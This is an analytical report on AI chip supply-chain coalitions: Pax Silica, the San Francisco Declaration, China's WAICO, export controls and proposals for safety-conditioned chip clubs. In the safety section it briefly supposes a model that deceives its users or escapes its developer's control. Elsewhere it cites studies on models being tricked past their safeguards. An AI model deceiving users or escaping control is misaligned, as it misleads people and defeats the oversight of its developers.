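Pax Silica is a US-led coalition of governments that cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025. Four of the five places that dominate AI chip production have signed its founding declaration, and the fifth, Taiwan, has endorsed its principles separately. The coalition therefore brings together every supplier that a chip club would need. But its members have not agreed on what a buyer must do to obtain a chip, and each still decides this under its own export laws.

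### A declaration without obligations

According to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), seven governments signed the founding text on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD had guest status. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the founders, but both signed only in 2026.

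The *Pax Silica Declaration* fits on two pages. Its signatories "recognize", "encourage" and "endeavor", but promise nothing that another government could hold them to. The declaration sets up no secretariat, voting rule or procedure for removing a member, and it does not mention the UN.

Two passages concern chip exports. In one, the signatories stress cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies". The word "respective" leaves each government in control of its own export law. In the other, they say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology, but they do not define a trusted partner or explain how a country becomes one.

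The coalition grew quickly. Seven more governments, including India, Qatar and the UAE, had joined by early summer 2026. Tanner and colleagues count ten new partners at the second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24 signatories. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, counts 25 by August, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The two later counts agree if the EU is one of the 25 signatories and Taiwan is not.

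The Dutch signature brought in the only maker of EUV lithography machines. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty", and notes that it came shortly after a package of measures to strengthen the European chip industry. Elcano argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy has weakened its bargaining power. Because the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed separately, Washington can still deal with each of them individually.

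### The June statement, the fund and the pilot in Panama

The June summit produced a second text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States and 34 other governments signed. By count, at least eleven of them had not signed the declaration at that point. Unlike the declaration, which is about supply chains, the statement is about how governments should treat AI itself. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

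American officials prefer to point to projects. IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), a report from an Indian news agency, describes the initiative as focused on tangible outcomes. It is unclear how much funding the projects have. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. According to Tanner and colleagues, the money comes from an international technology fund that Congress created under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip production. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times says it could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million the government had committed or spent.

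The most concrete project is a shipment-tracking system called the Silicon Highway, which is to begin with Panama's ports and customs authorities. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A shipper of chips, AI equipment or critical minerals registers the cargo with a digital credential that others can verify cryptographically.
2. Software compares the cargo manifest, customs declaration and shipping records, and estimates the risk that something is wrong.
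3. Customs officers clear qualifying cargo faster and concentrate their inspections on the rest.

If the pilot succeeds, the State Department wants to extend the system to other Pax Silica economies. It invited bids for up to three awards of at most $50 million each. The competition probably dates from 1 July. Bureaucracy Times gives the date as 12 August, but Tanner and colleagues had already described a 1 July notice in a briefing published on 11 August. Applications closed on 20 August. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no evidence of a winner or of a system in operation, though it may have missed an award.

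The Silicon Highway resembles the Kimberley Process, since both attach a verifiable document to a shipment. But a diamond without a certificate may not cross the border, while a chip outside the Silicon Highway would only wait longer at customs. Faster clearance would persuade few companies to accept a demanding condition. Still, reliable records of where chips go would help any government that later wanted to enforce such a condition.

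### The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026

The largest change since the summer came on 15 November 2026, when the seven founding governments, along with India, Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories adopted a common framework for identifying two kinds of assets to protect.

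The first is sensitive technology, which includes software, materials, components and know-how. A technology qualifies if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could give them a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or otherwise endanger security. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems.

The ten governments also proposed five working groups on pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in major industries, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. As in the first declaration, the signatories called for stronger enforcement of national policies. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the text creates no automatic trade bans or treaty-like obligations.

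A shared definition of sensitive technology is still a step towards a supplier club. The Zangger Committee began in much the same way, and later wrote a trigger list and conditions for buyers. The San Francisco signatories have criteria for sensitive technology but no conditions for buyers, and two of the most important suppliers did not sign.

| Supplier | Main strength | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
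|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| Japan | Chip-making materials | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| Netherlands | EUV lithography machines | Signed June 2026 | Did not sign |
| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging | Endorsed the principles separately | Did not sign |

The Netherlands and Taiwan may join later, since the signing took place at a retreat for founders. Until they do, the group working on technology protection lacks the firms that make the most advanced chipmaking machines and processors.

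Neither declaration names China, but *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. "Exclusive" is a fair description of the November text. "Blockading" is harder to justify, because any blockade comes from national export controls, most of which Washington and its allies imposed before Pax Silica began.

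### Is it a supplier club?

Pax Silica's membership is limited, like a supplier club's, because governments join by arrangement with Washington. Bean reports criticism that the coalition leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

Not all of Pax Silica's members supply chips. The main producers are in it, but so are Panama, which matters for its canal and ports, and Chile and Argentina, which mine minerals. Qatar and the UAE bring capital and energy and are also large buyers of chips. A club of sellers that includes some of its biggest customers will find it difficult to agree on strict terms of sale. But those customers would be less likely to reject the terms as imposed from outside, which was the main complaint against the Australia Group and FATF.

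Pax Silica is not a supplier club in its terms of sale, because its members have not agreed on any condition of supply and its founding declaration does not oblige one member to respect another's refusal to sell. It would not need a treaty to adopt the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule on notifying other members of refusals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers have called the coalition a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints, but that the State Department has always presented it as more about AI than semiconductors.

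Pax Silica is therefore a supply-chain coalition. Its members want more factories, more mines and less dependence on unreliable sources, and they can pursue these goals without setting conditions that third countries must meet to buy processors.

### Who sets the conditions of supply

The conditions that buyers face come from national law, above all American law. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in 2023 it extended the requirement to several dozen other countries. It also claims authority over many goods made abroad with American software or equipment, so it can stop a factory in Taiwan from shipping a processor that never enters the United States.

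In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to turn these controls into a worldwide system, known as the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Around 120 countries in between faced national caps, but their companies could obtain more chips by meeting American security standards. The rule would have imposed a real condition of supply on those countries, written by the United States alone.

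The rule never took full effect, because the Trump administration announced its repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would stifle innovation and had offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The second argument helps explain the form that Pax Silica took. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had been in the first tier, while Israel, Singapore, India and the UAE had been in the second. It would have been awkward for the United States to lead a coalition that included all seven while rationing chips to four of them.

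According to press reports in March 2026, the Commerce Department had revived the idea of a worldwide rule, drafting a regulation that would require American approval for exports of advanced AI chips to almost any country. Small orders would have gone through a simple review, and larger ones would have needed assurances from the buyer's government. For the largest, officials considered asking the buyer's country to invest in American AI infrastructure. The department withdrew the draft from review by other agencies later that month.

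The assurances in this draft resembled those that nuclear suppliers demand from a buyer's government. But the proposed investment had nothing to do with safety, and it suggests what a powerful supplier may ask for when no one else has a say in the conditions. A chip club could restrain such demands if its other members insisted on a common list of what suppliers may ask for, but Pax Silica's members have not agreed on one.

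Without a general rule, the United States sets conditions case by case. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips to G42, an AI company in the UAE, subject to security and reporting requirements. The UAE joined Pax Silica two months later, but membership did not remove the need for a licence. In January 2026 the Commerce Department also made it possible to sell the H200, a powerful but older NVIDIA chip, to approved customers in China. The terms included independent testing in the United States and a limit on volume relative to American sales. China, which is outside the coalition and presumed to be its target, could thus apply for American chips under published conditions.

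The Netherlands and Japan control exports of chip-making machines. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, and since September 2023 it has also required licences for the company's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, an older technology than EUV. It widened these controls in 2024 and 2025. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment in July 2023, with easier procedures for 42 friendly destinations. Neither government named China in its rules, but both acted after talks with Washington in January 2023.

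Those talks came closest to being a real supplier club for chips. Three governments that controlled separate chokepoints discussed what to withhold, and each then changed its own law. They published no joint agreement and invited no buyers. They also wanted to deny machines to one country rather than set conditions that any buyer could meet, so their arrangement offers little to anyone who wants to use chip exports to promote safety.

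South Korea has less freedom than Japan or the Netherlands. In December 2024 the United States exempted those two countries from its rules on foreign-made goods because they had comparable controls on equipment, but it did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan. Samsung and SK Hynix also run memory factories in China that need American equipment. In August 2025 Washington cancelled the companies' standing permission to supply those factories, and it later replaced this with annual approvals. When South Korea became a founding signatory of Pax Silica in December 2025, two of its largest companies were waiting for American permission to equip their plants in China, so any coordination inside the coalition would be between unequal partners.

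### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

Countries need AI models as well as chips, and a supplier can withhold either. In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the newest models from the American company Anthropic. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) covered the restrictions alongside the opening of the Washington summit, where the State Department was promoting a shared international commitment on the future of AI.

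The measure came at a bad time for the coalition, whose founding text promises to try to give trusted partners access to AI technology, including the most advanced models. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, who co-wrote the briefing by Tanner and colleagues, called the measure an embargo in the title of a July commentary and argued that it "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

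America's allies joined the coalition despite the restrictions. The European Commission signed the declaration on 25 June, and Germany and the Netherlands joined at the same summit. They may have thought that membership would help them get access in future, or they may simply have been carrying out an earlier decision. Their signatures do not show that they were content with the restrictions. The EU's technological sovereignty package, which preceded its signature, already aimed to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, and an American decision to withhold models makes that policy easier to defend.

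Other buyers can see from this episode that membership does not guarantee access to models. A member that loses access cannot appeal to the declaration, because its partners promised only to try ("endeavor").

### Does Pax Silica make AI safer?

Pax Silica has no AI safety function in the usual sense. In the declaration, the signatories call trustworthy systems "essential" but do not mention testing models, reporting accidents or limiting dangerous capabilities. The signatories of the AI Opportunity statement favour growth over strict regulation. IANS reports that the Trump administration regards AI as an economic driver rather than a technology to constrain. Helberg, the Under Secretary of State who runs the initiative, told IANS that "there's no ceiling to technology".

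The San Francisco working group on security and resilience is a partial exception. If its members prevent criminals or hostile states from stealing advanced technology, they will reduce one kind of danger. But they aim to protect technology from outsiders, and a model that deceives its users or escapes its developer's control would be just as dangerous if nobody had stolen it.

The United States does some safety work at home. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

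That last point is an obstacle for anyone who hopes Pax Silica will make safety tests a condition of chip sales. Washington would be asking foreign buyers to accept a requirement that it declined to impose on American developers in the order. The restrictions on Anthropic in the same month show that the government will still intervene when it is worried enough, but an emergency decision about one company is a poor basis for a rule that other countries could plan around.

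### The United States and the UN bodies

The United States did not stop the UN from creating the Panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly adopted their terms by consensus in August 2025, and any member could have prevented that consensus by calling for a vote. A month later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

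In February 2026 the Secretary-General's list of 40 Panel members came before the Assembly, and this time the United States demanded a vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to a Russian expert on the list rather than to the Panel itself.

Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the US mission, objected that the Panel was a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and that AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate. She also objected that the selection of members had not been transparent, and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

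The Panel's mandate is non-prescriptive, which addresses the complaint about dictating quite well. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, defended the Panel as an independent source of scientific knowledge that would let all countries, whatever their technical capacity, take part in AI decisions on a more equal footing. At the Geneva Dialogue in July, the EU also stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

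The American objection to the selection process is stronger. The Assembly could only accept or reject the Secretary-General's whole list, so governments could not choose between individual candidates. But if they could have, authoritarian governments would have gained the influence that Lovelace warned about. The United States would struggle to get both a selection process that governments control and a Panel protected from the governments Washington distrusts.

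The American speaker in Geneva was Katie Strickland, a working-level official who is a senior adviser in the White House science office. According to Tanner and colleagues, she emphasised adoption, economic growth and the use of AI in ways that preserve liberty. These are also the themes of the AI Opportunity statement. The United States is therefore still taking part in the Geneva discussions, but it is building support for its own approach elsewhere.

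The United States' partners have not followed it out of the UN's work on AI. Most American allies voted for the Panel in February, and several of them signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June. The EU signed in Washington and supported the Panel in Geneva within a few weeks. These governments treat working with the United States on supply chains as compatible with working on AI governance at the UN. American opposition would probably defeat a proposal to make Pax Silica answer to the UN, but some coalition members would also resist using it against the UN.

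### How Pax Silica deals with Taiwan

Taiwan, the main maker of advanced processors, has had no seat at the UN since 1971, when the General Assembly recognised the People's Republic as the only lawful representative of China. Taiwan therefore had no vote on the Panel.

Taiwan attended the launch of Pax Silica as a guest and later endorsed the coalition's principles in a separate joint statement, without becoming a signatory. This spares other governments from having to decide whether to sign a document alongside Taiwan. Costa Rica, Panama and El Salvador, which all broke off relations with Taiwan between 2007 and 2018 to recognise Beijing, would each have risked a quarrel with China by doing so.

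A drawback of this arrangement is that Taiwan supports the principles but did not sign them alongside the others, and it is not in the group of ten that now defines sensitive technology. In practice, Taiwan's consent to controls matters most. It has its own export law, and in June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of customers that need a licence. American rules also apply to TSMC. A condition of supply could therefore cover Taiwanese chips even if Taiwan never became a full member of the coalition.

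Linking a chip club to the UN would be much harder. The club could send the Dialogue a report on its work, but Taiwan could not present it, and China would probably object if the report described Taiwan as a participating government. The club's members could avoid this by reporting separately on their own exports. The UN would then receive detailed reports from the other members but none from Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.

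### Governments with a part in both processes

No official channel connects Pax Silica with the UN bodies, but several governments have worked in both.

- **South Korea** signed both Pax Silica declarations, and its ambassador, Cha Ji-hoon, co-chairs the 2027 Dialogue. It is the only one of these countries that holds a chokepoint.
- **El Salvador** co-chaired the first Dialogue and joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before that meeting opened in Geneva.
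- **Costa Rica** led the negotiations on resolution 79/325 together with Spain, and joined Pax Silica at the same summit as El Salvador.

The EU could also help, because it signed the declaration and speaks in the Dialogue. Estonia, the other Co-Chair of 2026, and Spain are both EU members, but neither was among the governments that signed individually in June. Kazakhstan has also joined a third group, China's new AI organisation.

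South Korea has the best opportunity to act as a go-between for buyers and suppliers. It will hear what buyers want in the consultations before May 2027, and what suppliers are prepared to offer in the Pax Silica working groups. It could then tell each side what the other might accept, without asking the United States to recognise any UN authority. South Korea has reason to be careful, because its factories in China depend on American licences. China is also likely to watch both Co-Chairs closely, because the other one represents Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the few countries that still recognise Taiwan.

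El Salvador and Costa Rica know the UN process better than almost anyone, but they have little leverage over chip exports. They are useful because they can explain what governments said in the negotiations when a supplier claims that the UN's members would never accept safety conditions, or would accept any condition in return for chips.

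## The World AI Cooperation Organization: China's alternative body

Thirty-eight states, most of them developing countries, have signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host in Shanghai. WAICO promises its members training, technology and a role in writing technical standards, but has no known rules on who may buy chips. It still matters to a chip club because many possible buyers belong to it and China controls minerals that chip makers need.

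### From a speech to a signed agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China had already spent two years preparing for it. President Xi Jinping put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI to development and national sovereignty. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) notes that the resolution was introduced by a group of eighty countries and UN entities co-chaired by China and Zambia.

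Representatives of 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN Dialogue opened in Geneva. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members. India sent officials to the Shanghai conference but did not join. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, in India's World, attributes this partly to concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies.

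China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first signatory to do so, and *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a comment in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, still described the organisation as being in preparation. Treaties of this kind usually take effect only after several states have ratified them, so WAICO probably did not yet legally exist in mid-November.

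The agreement gives WAICO two main organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council may also set up working groups and admit other states or international organisations as observers. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives no voting rule and says that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. The voting rule will determine whether the other members can outvote China, the dominant member.

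WAICO's three priorities are building AI capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need technology with those that can provide it, and supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards. At the launch, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global (2026). His promises did not include chips, though Cambodia's prime minister asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power.

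### Contested multilateralism

In 2014 Julia Morse and Robert Keohane described a pattern they called contested multilateralism, in which governments or other actors use one multilateral institution to challenge the rules, practices or mission of another. They may move an issue to an existing institution, which is called regime shifting, or build a new one, which is called competitive regime creation.

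Morse and Keohane expect this when a coalition is dissatisfied with an institution, cannot reform it from within, and has a credible alternative. For example, Germany and other governments thought that the International Energy Agency, a club of rich oil-importing countries, gave too little attention to renewable energy. In 2009 they founded the International Renewable Energy Agency and opened it to all UN members.

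Guey and colleagues argue that competitive regime creation is the best framework for understanding WAICO. Whether the framework fits depends on which institution WAICO is supposed to challenge.

China has little reason to be dissatisfied with the UN General Assembly, where developing countries hold the majority and which adopted China's 2024 resolution without a vote. China's 2025 action plan calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. China does dislike some parts of the UN system. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from CEIAS, an institute in Bratislava, includes one by Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19. He writes that Beijing prefers UN processes led by governments to those in which companies and campaigners also take part, such as the Internet Governance Forum. That preference may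 lead China to favour one UN process over another, but gives it no reason to replace the UN.

The theory better fits the groups in which richer countries have written AI principles, such as the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). GPAI's founders defined it by shared democratic values, which kept China out, so China could not have reformed it from within. SESEC calls WAICO a developing-country counterpart to GPAI.

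Pax Silica cannot have been the original target, because the State Department launched it five months after Li's speech. American export controls are a more plausible target, since they date from 2022. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese research institute that contrasts WAICO's openness with American export controls and small, exclusive groups. In Shanghai Xi also criticised governments for stretching the idea of national security too far.

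But WAICO does not coordinate chip production, as the US-led coalition does, and it cannot overrule American export licensing decisions or supply a substitute for a processor that Washington has refused. It would be more a political opponent of a chip club than a second supplier, because it competes with the United States for partners and may help governments that resent the export controls to object together.

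### How the 15-institution study scored WAICO

Guey and colleagues finished their study in June 2026, a month before the signing. They sorted the fifteen institutions by entry rule: shared values, capability, region, a limited club, or open to all. They also scored each one on breadth of membership, from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body, and on attention to the gap between rich and poor countries, from 0 to 2.

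To measure purpose, they scored each founding text's emphasis on seven groups of principles at 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of those scores make up the orientation measure:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The measure of formal structure was how many of five features an institution had: a published charter, its own secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a clear list of members.

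| Institution | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Open | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| GPAI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| G7 code of conduct | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |

WAICO and the UN bodies score the same on breadth and development, so their difference in orientation comes from the other four principles. Only China's 2023 initiative, a declaration with no organisation behind it, combined open membership with a score close to WAICO's.

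The formula slightly overstates the significance of this gap. It adds the scores for three principles and subtracts the scores for two, so an institution that gave full weight to all five would score +1, not 0. WAICO is only one point above that balanced score, and the UN bodies are one point below it. The sum also treats a strong commitment to human rights as interchangeable with a strong commitment to safety. The separate safety score would be much more useful to a chip club that wanted safety conditions.

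A larger problem is that WAICO had no founding treaty when the study scored it. Guey and colleagues relied on China's statements of intent, whereas several of the other texts had been negotiated. A country can promise openness, development and safety together in an announcement, but often has to choose among them in negotiations. The study acknowledges this weakness and therefore treats formal structure separately.

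WAICO's score for formal structure is already out of date. The signed agreement gives it a charter and a list of members and provides for a secretariat, which would raise its score to about three points, the same as the UN bodies. They would be equal only on paper, because the UN Panel has published a report and the Dialogue has met, while WAICO has not yet shown that it can do anything.

Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO's members would be mostly developing countries, that its agreement would impose no political test, and that its membership would overlap little with GPAI's. All three predictions have held so far, although Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both organisations.

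### Does WAICO stand under the UN?

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. This reference to the Charter is weak evidence that WAICO is subordinate to the UN. NATO's founding treaty also affirms the Charter's purposes, yet the General Assembly does not direct NATO.

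SESEC reports a stronger commitment, that WAICO will help implement the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the Panel and the Dialogue. On Pratt's five-point scale of deference, a promise to carry out another institution's rules would probably score four. A five requires explicit acceptance of the other institution's authority, and the word "independent" suggests the opposite. WAICO also has no known duty to report to the UN, so it is not subordinate by Henning and Pratt's test, though it acknowledges the UN more fully than Pax Silica does.

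António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing. In a speech the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The remark gives WAICO no UN mandate. His attendance was a courtesy that China can use in its publicity, but it is worth much less than the General Assembly resolutions behind the Kimberley Process.

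Guterres also told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Chinese officials could quote this against a chip club, but critics could also quote it against WAICO, which one country designed and will host.

The UN and WAICO may also do some of the same work. According to Caixin Global, Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for AI capacity-building, and that the UN would soon propose a development fund for AI. WAICO plans to train officials and spread technology in many of the same countries. Donors and governments may have to choose between the two programmes, even if the institutions remain on good terms.

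### Supporters and sceptics

Supporters argue that developing countries need an organisation of their own. Economic Daily complains that these countries are badly under-represented in AI governance, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in the field. The complaint has some basis, since none of the eight Western and like-minded institutions that Guey and colleagues examined made development a central goal, and six received the lowest possible score for it.

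The argument about representation is weaker when WAICO is compared with the UN, where all these states already have a seat. WAICO's practical appeal is that China has technology to share. China's leading AI models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) quotes an Asian diplomat who told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

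Sceptics have different concerns about WAICO. Caster thinks it could make state control of information seem normal, even if it never displaces another institution, because officials who train together and share standards gradually come to share assumptions. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly groups together projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that Chinese norms are more likely to spread through models and infrastructure than through WAICO's documents.

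Basu expected WAICO to build agreement among its members first and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Guey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and call WAICO "a caucus with an address". This reading seems the most convincing, because coordinating positions requires neither a large budget nor binding rules. The 38 members make up about a fifth of the UN, too few to win a vote alone. But governments are to negotiate the "common understandings" of 2027 by consultation, and a bloc of that size could make it hard to include any sentence supporting conditions on chip supply.

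It is uncertain whether the members would act as a bloc. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not endorsed China's new institutions. Many have since signed, but it is still true, as Basu also observed, that many of these governments deal with China, Europe and the United States at the same time and avoid taking sides in disputes over values.

Blablová suggests that WAICO could encourage stricter safety testing, and cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. If WAICO certified models that passed, a chip club that required safety tests would have to decide whether to accept those certificates. Accepting them would give China a part in deciding who qualified for the club's chips, but refusing would leave many buyers facing two sets of tests.

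### Countries in both camps

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. President Tokayev then offered to host WAICO's office for Central Asia and said that AI governance should cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics. Kazakhstan borders China and Russia and has minerals that members of both groups want, so it gains from keeping both groups interested.

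If a chip club refused to sell to WAICO members, it would turn away one of Pax Silica's own members. It would also lose influence over Brazil, Indonesia and many others, which would then have more reason to rely on Chinese hardware. If the club did sell to these countries, it would need good evidence of where the chips went, and its members might hesitate to share intelligence on smuggling with a government that also works closely with China.

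Some WAICO members are part of the chip industry. Factories in Malaysia and Vietnam package and test chips for American companies, including Intel. Neither country controls a chokepoint, but strict conditions would be harder to enforce without help from their customs officers.

These countries still depend on the chip suppliers even if they use open Chinese models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released just before the Shanghai conference, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Even if each parameter takes only half a byte, the model fills 1,400 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, so a user would need at least ten of them just to load the model. A free model therefore increases demand for advanced chips, and the suppliers keep their bargaining power until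 Chinese chips are good and plentiful enough to replace theirs.

### China's counter-leverage

China has its own chokepoints in the chip supply chain. It produces almost all of the world's primary gallium, which goes into some specialised chips, and refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets and precision parts of chip-making machines. It has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls.

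In October 2025 China went further and announced licensing rules for some foreign-made goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. It was to review license applications involving the most advanced chips case by case. The rules closely resembled American rules for foreign factories that use American tools. Within weeks the two governments reached a truce. China suspended its new rules for a year, and the United States did the same with a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms.

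The truce is the best evidence that Chinese counter-leverage works, because Washington gave up an export control, at least temporarily, to keep minerals flowing. The two governments also bargained over tariffs and other matters, so minerals were not the only reason for the concession. China's mineral leverage may also fade sooner than leverage from a monopoly on EUV machines. Other countries have ore and can build refineries, though this takes years and costs more than buying from China. Until they do, a chip club that offended Beijing could face material shortages in its own factories.

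On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would go through a simpler procedure. The ministry said that it wanted to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

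The proposal followed reports in August that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. Chatham House warned that such limits would make Chinese models less attractive. They would also weaken one of WAICO's selling points. Blablová had suggested that China might look like the more predictable partner after Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June, though India's World notes that the United States soon lifted those restrictions. If Beijing adopts its draft, a WAICO member that wants to run a new restricted model in its own data centre will need a Chinese licence for the model and may need an American one for the chips.

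## Proposals for a chip club with safety rules

Several researchers have proposed arrangements that would make AI safety a condition of buying chips, which neither Pax Silica nor WAICO does. Under these plans, a country could buy advanced chips, or sell its AI products abroad, only if it controlled the most dangerous AI development within its territory. The proposals differ on whether China should help run the arrangement or remain outside it.

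### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a club led by the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Members would make three promises:

1. They would regulate the most capable AI systems at home, to prevent catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks.
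2. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with members in the Global South.
3. They would act together, through export controls among other tools, to stop non-members from undercutting the first two promises.

A country would secure its access to chips by joining the club. Its regulators would then require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and would monitor the companies that use the most cloud computing. The club's rules would not cover models without such capabilities, so most AI companies would notice little change.

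A central organisation would publish common standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The club could check compliance through inspections by the organisation's experts, evaluations by other members, and the intelligence services of powerful members such as the United States. It could expel members that broke the rules, cutting them off from advanced chips and AI software.

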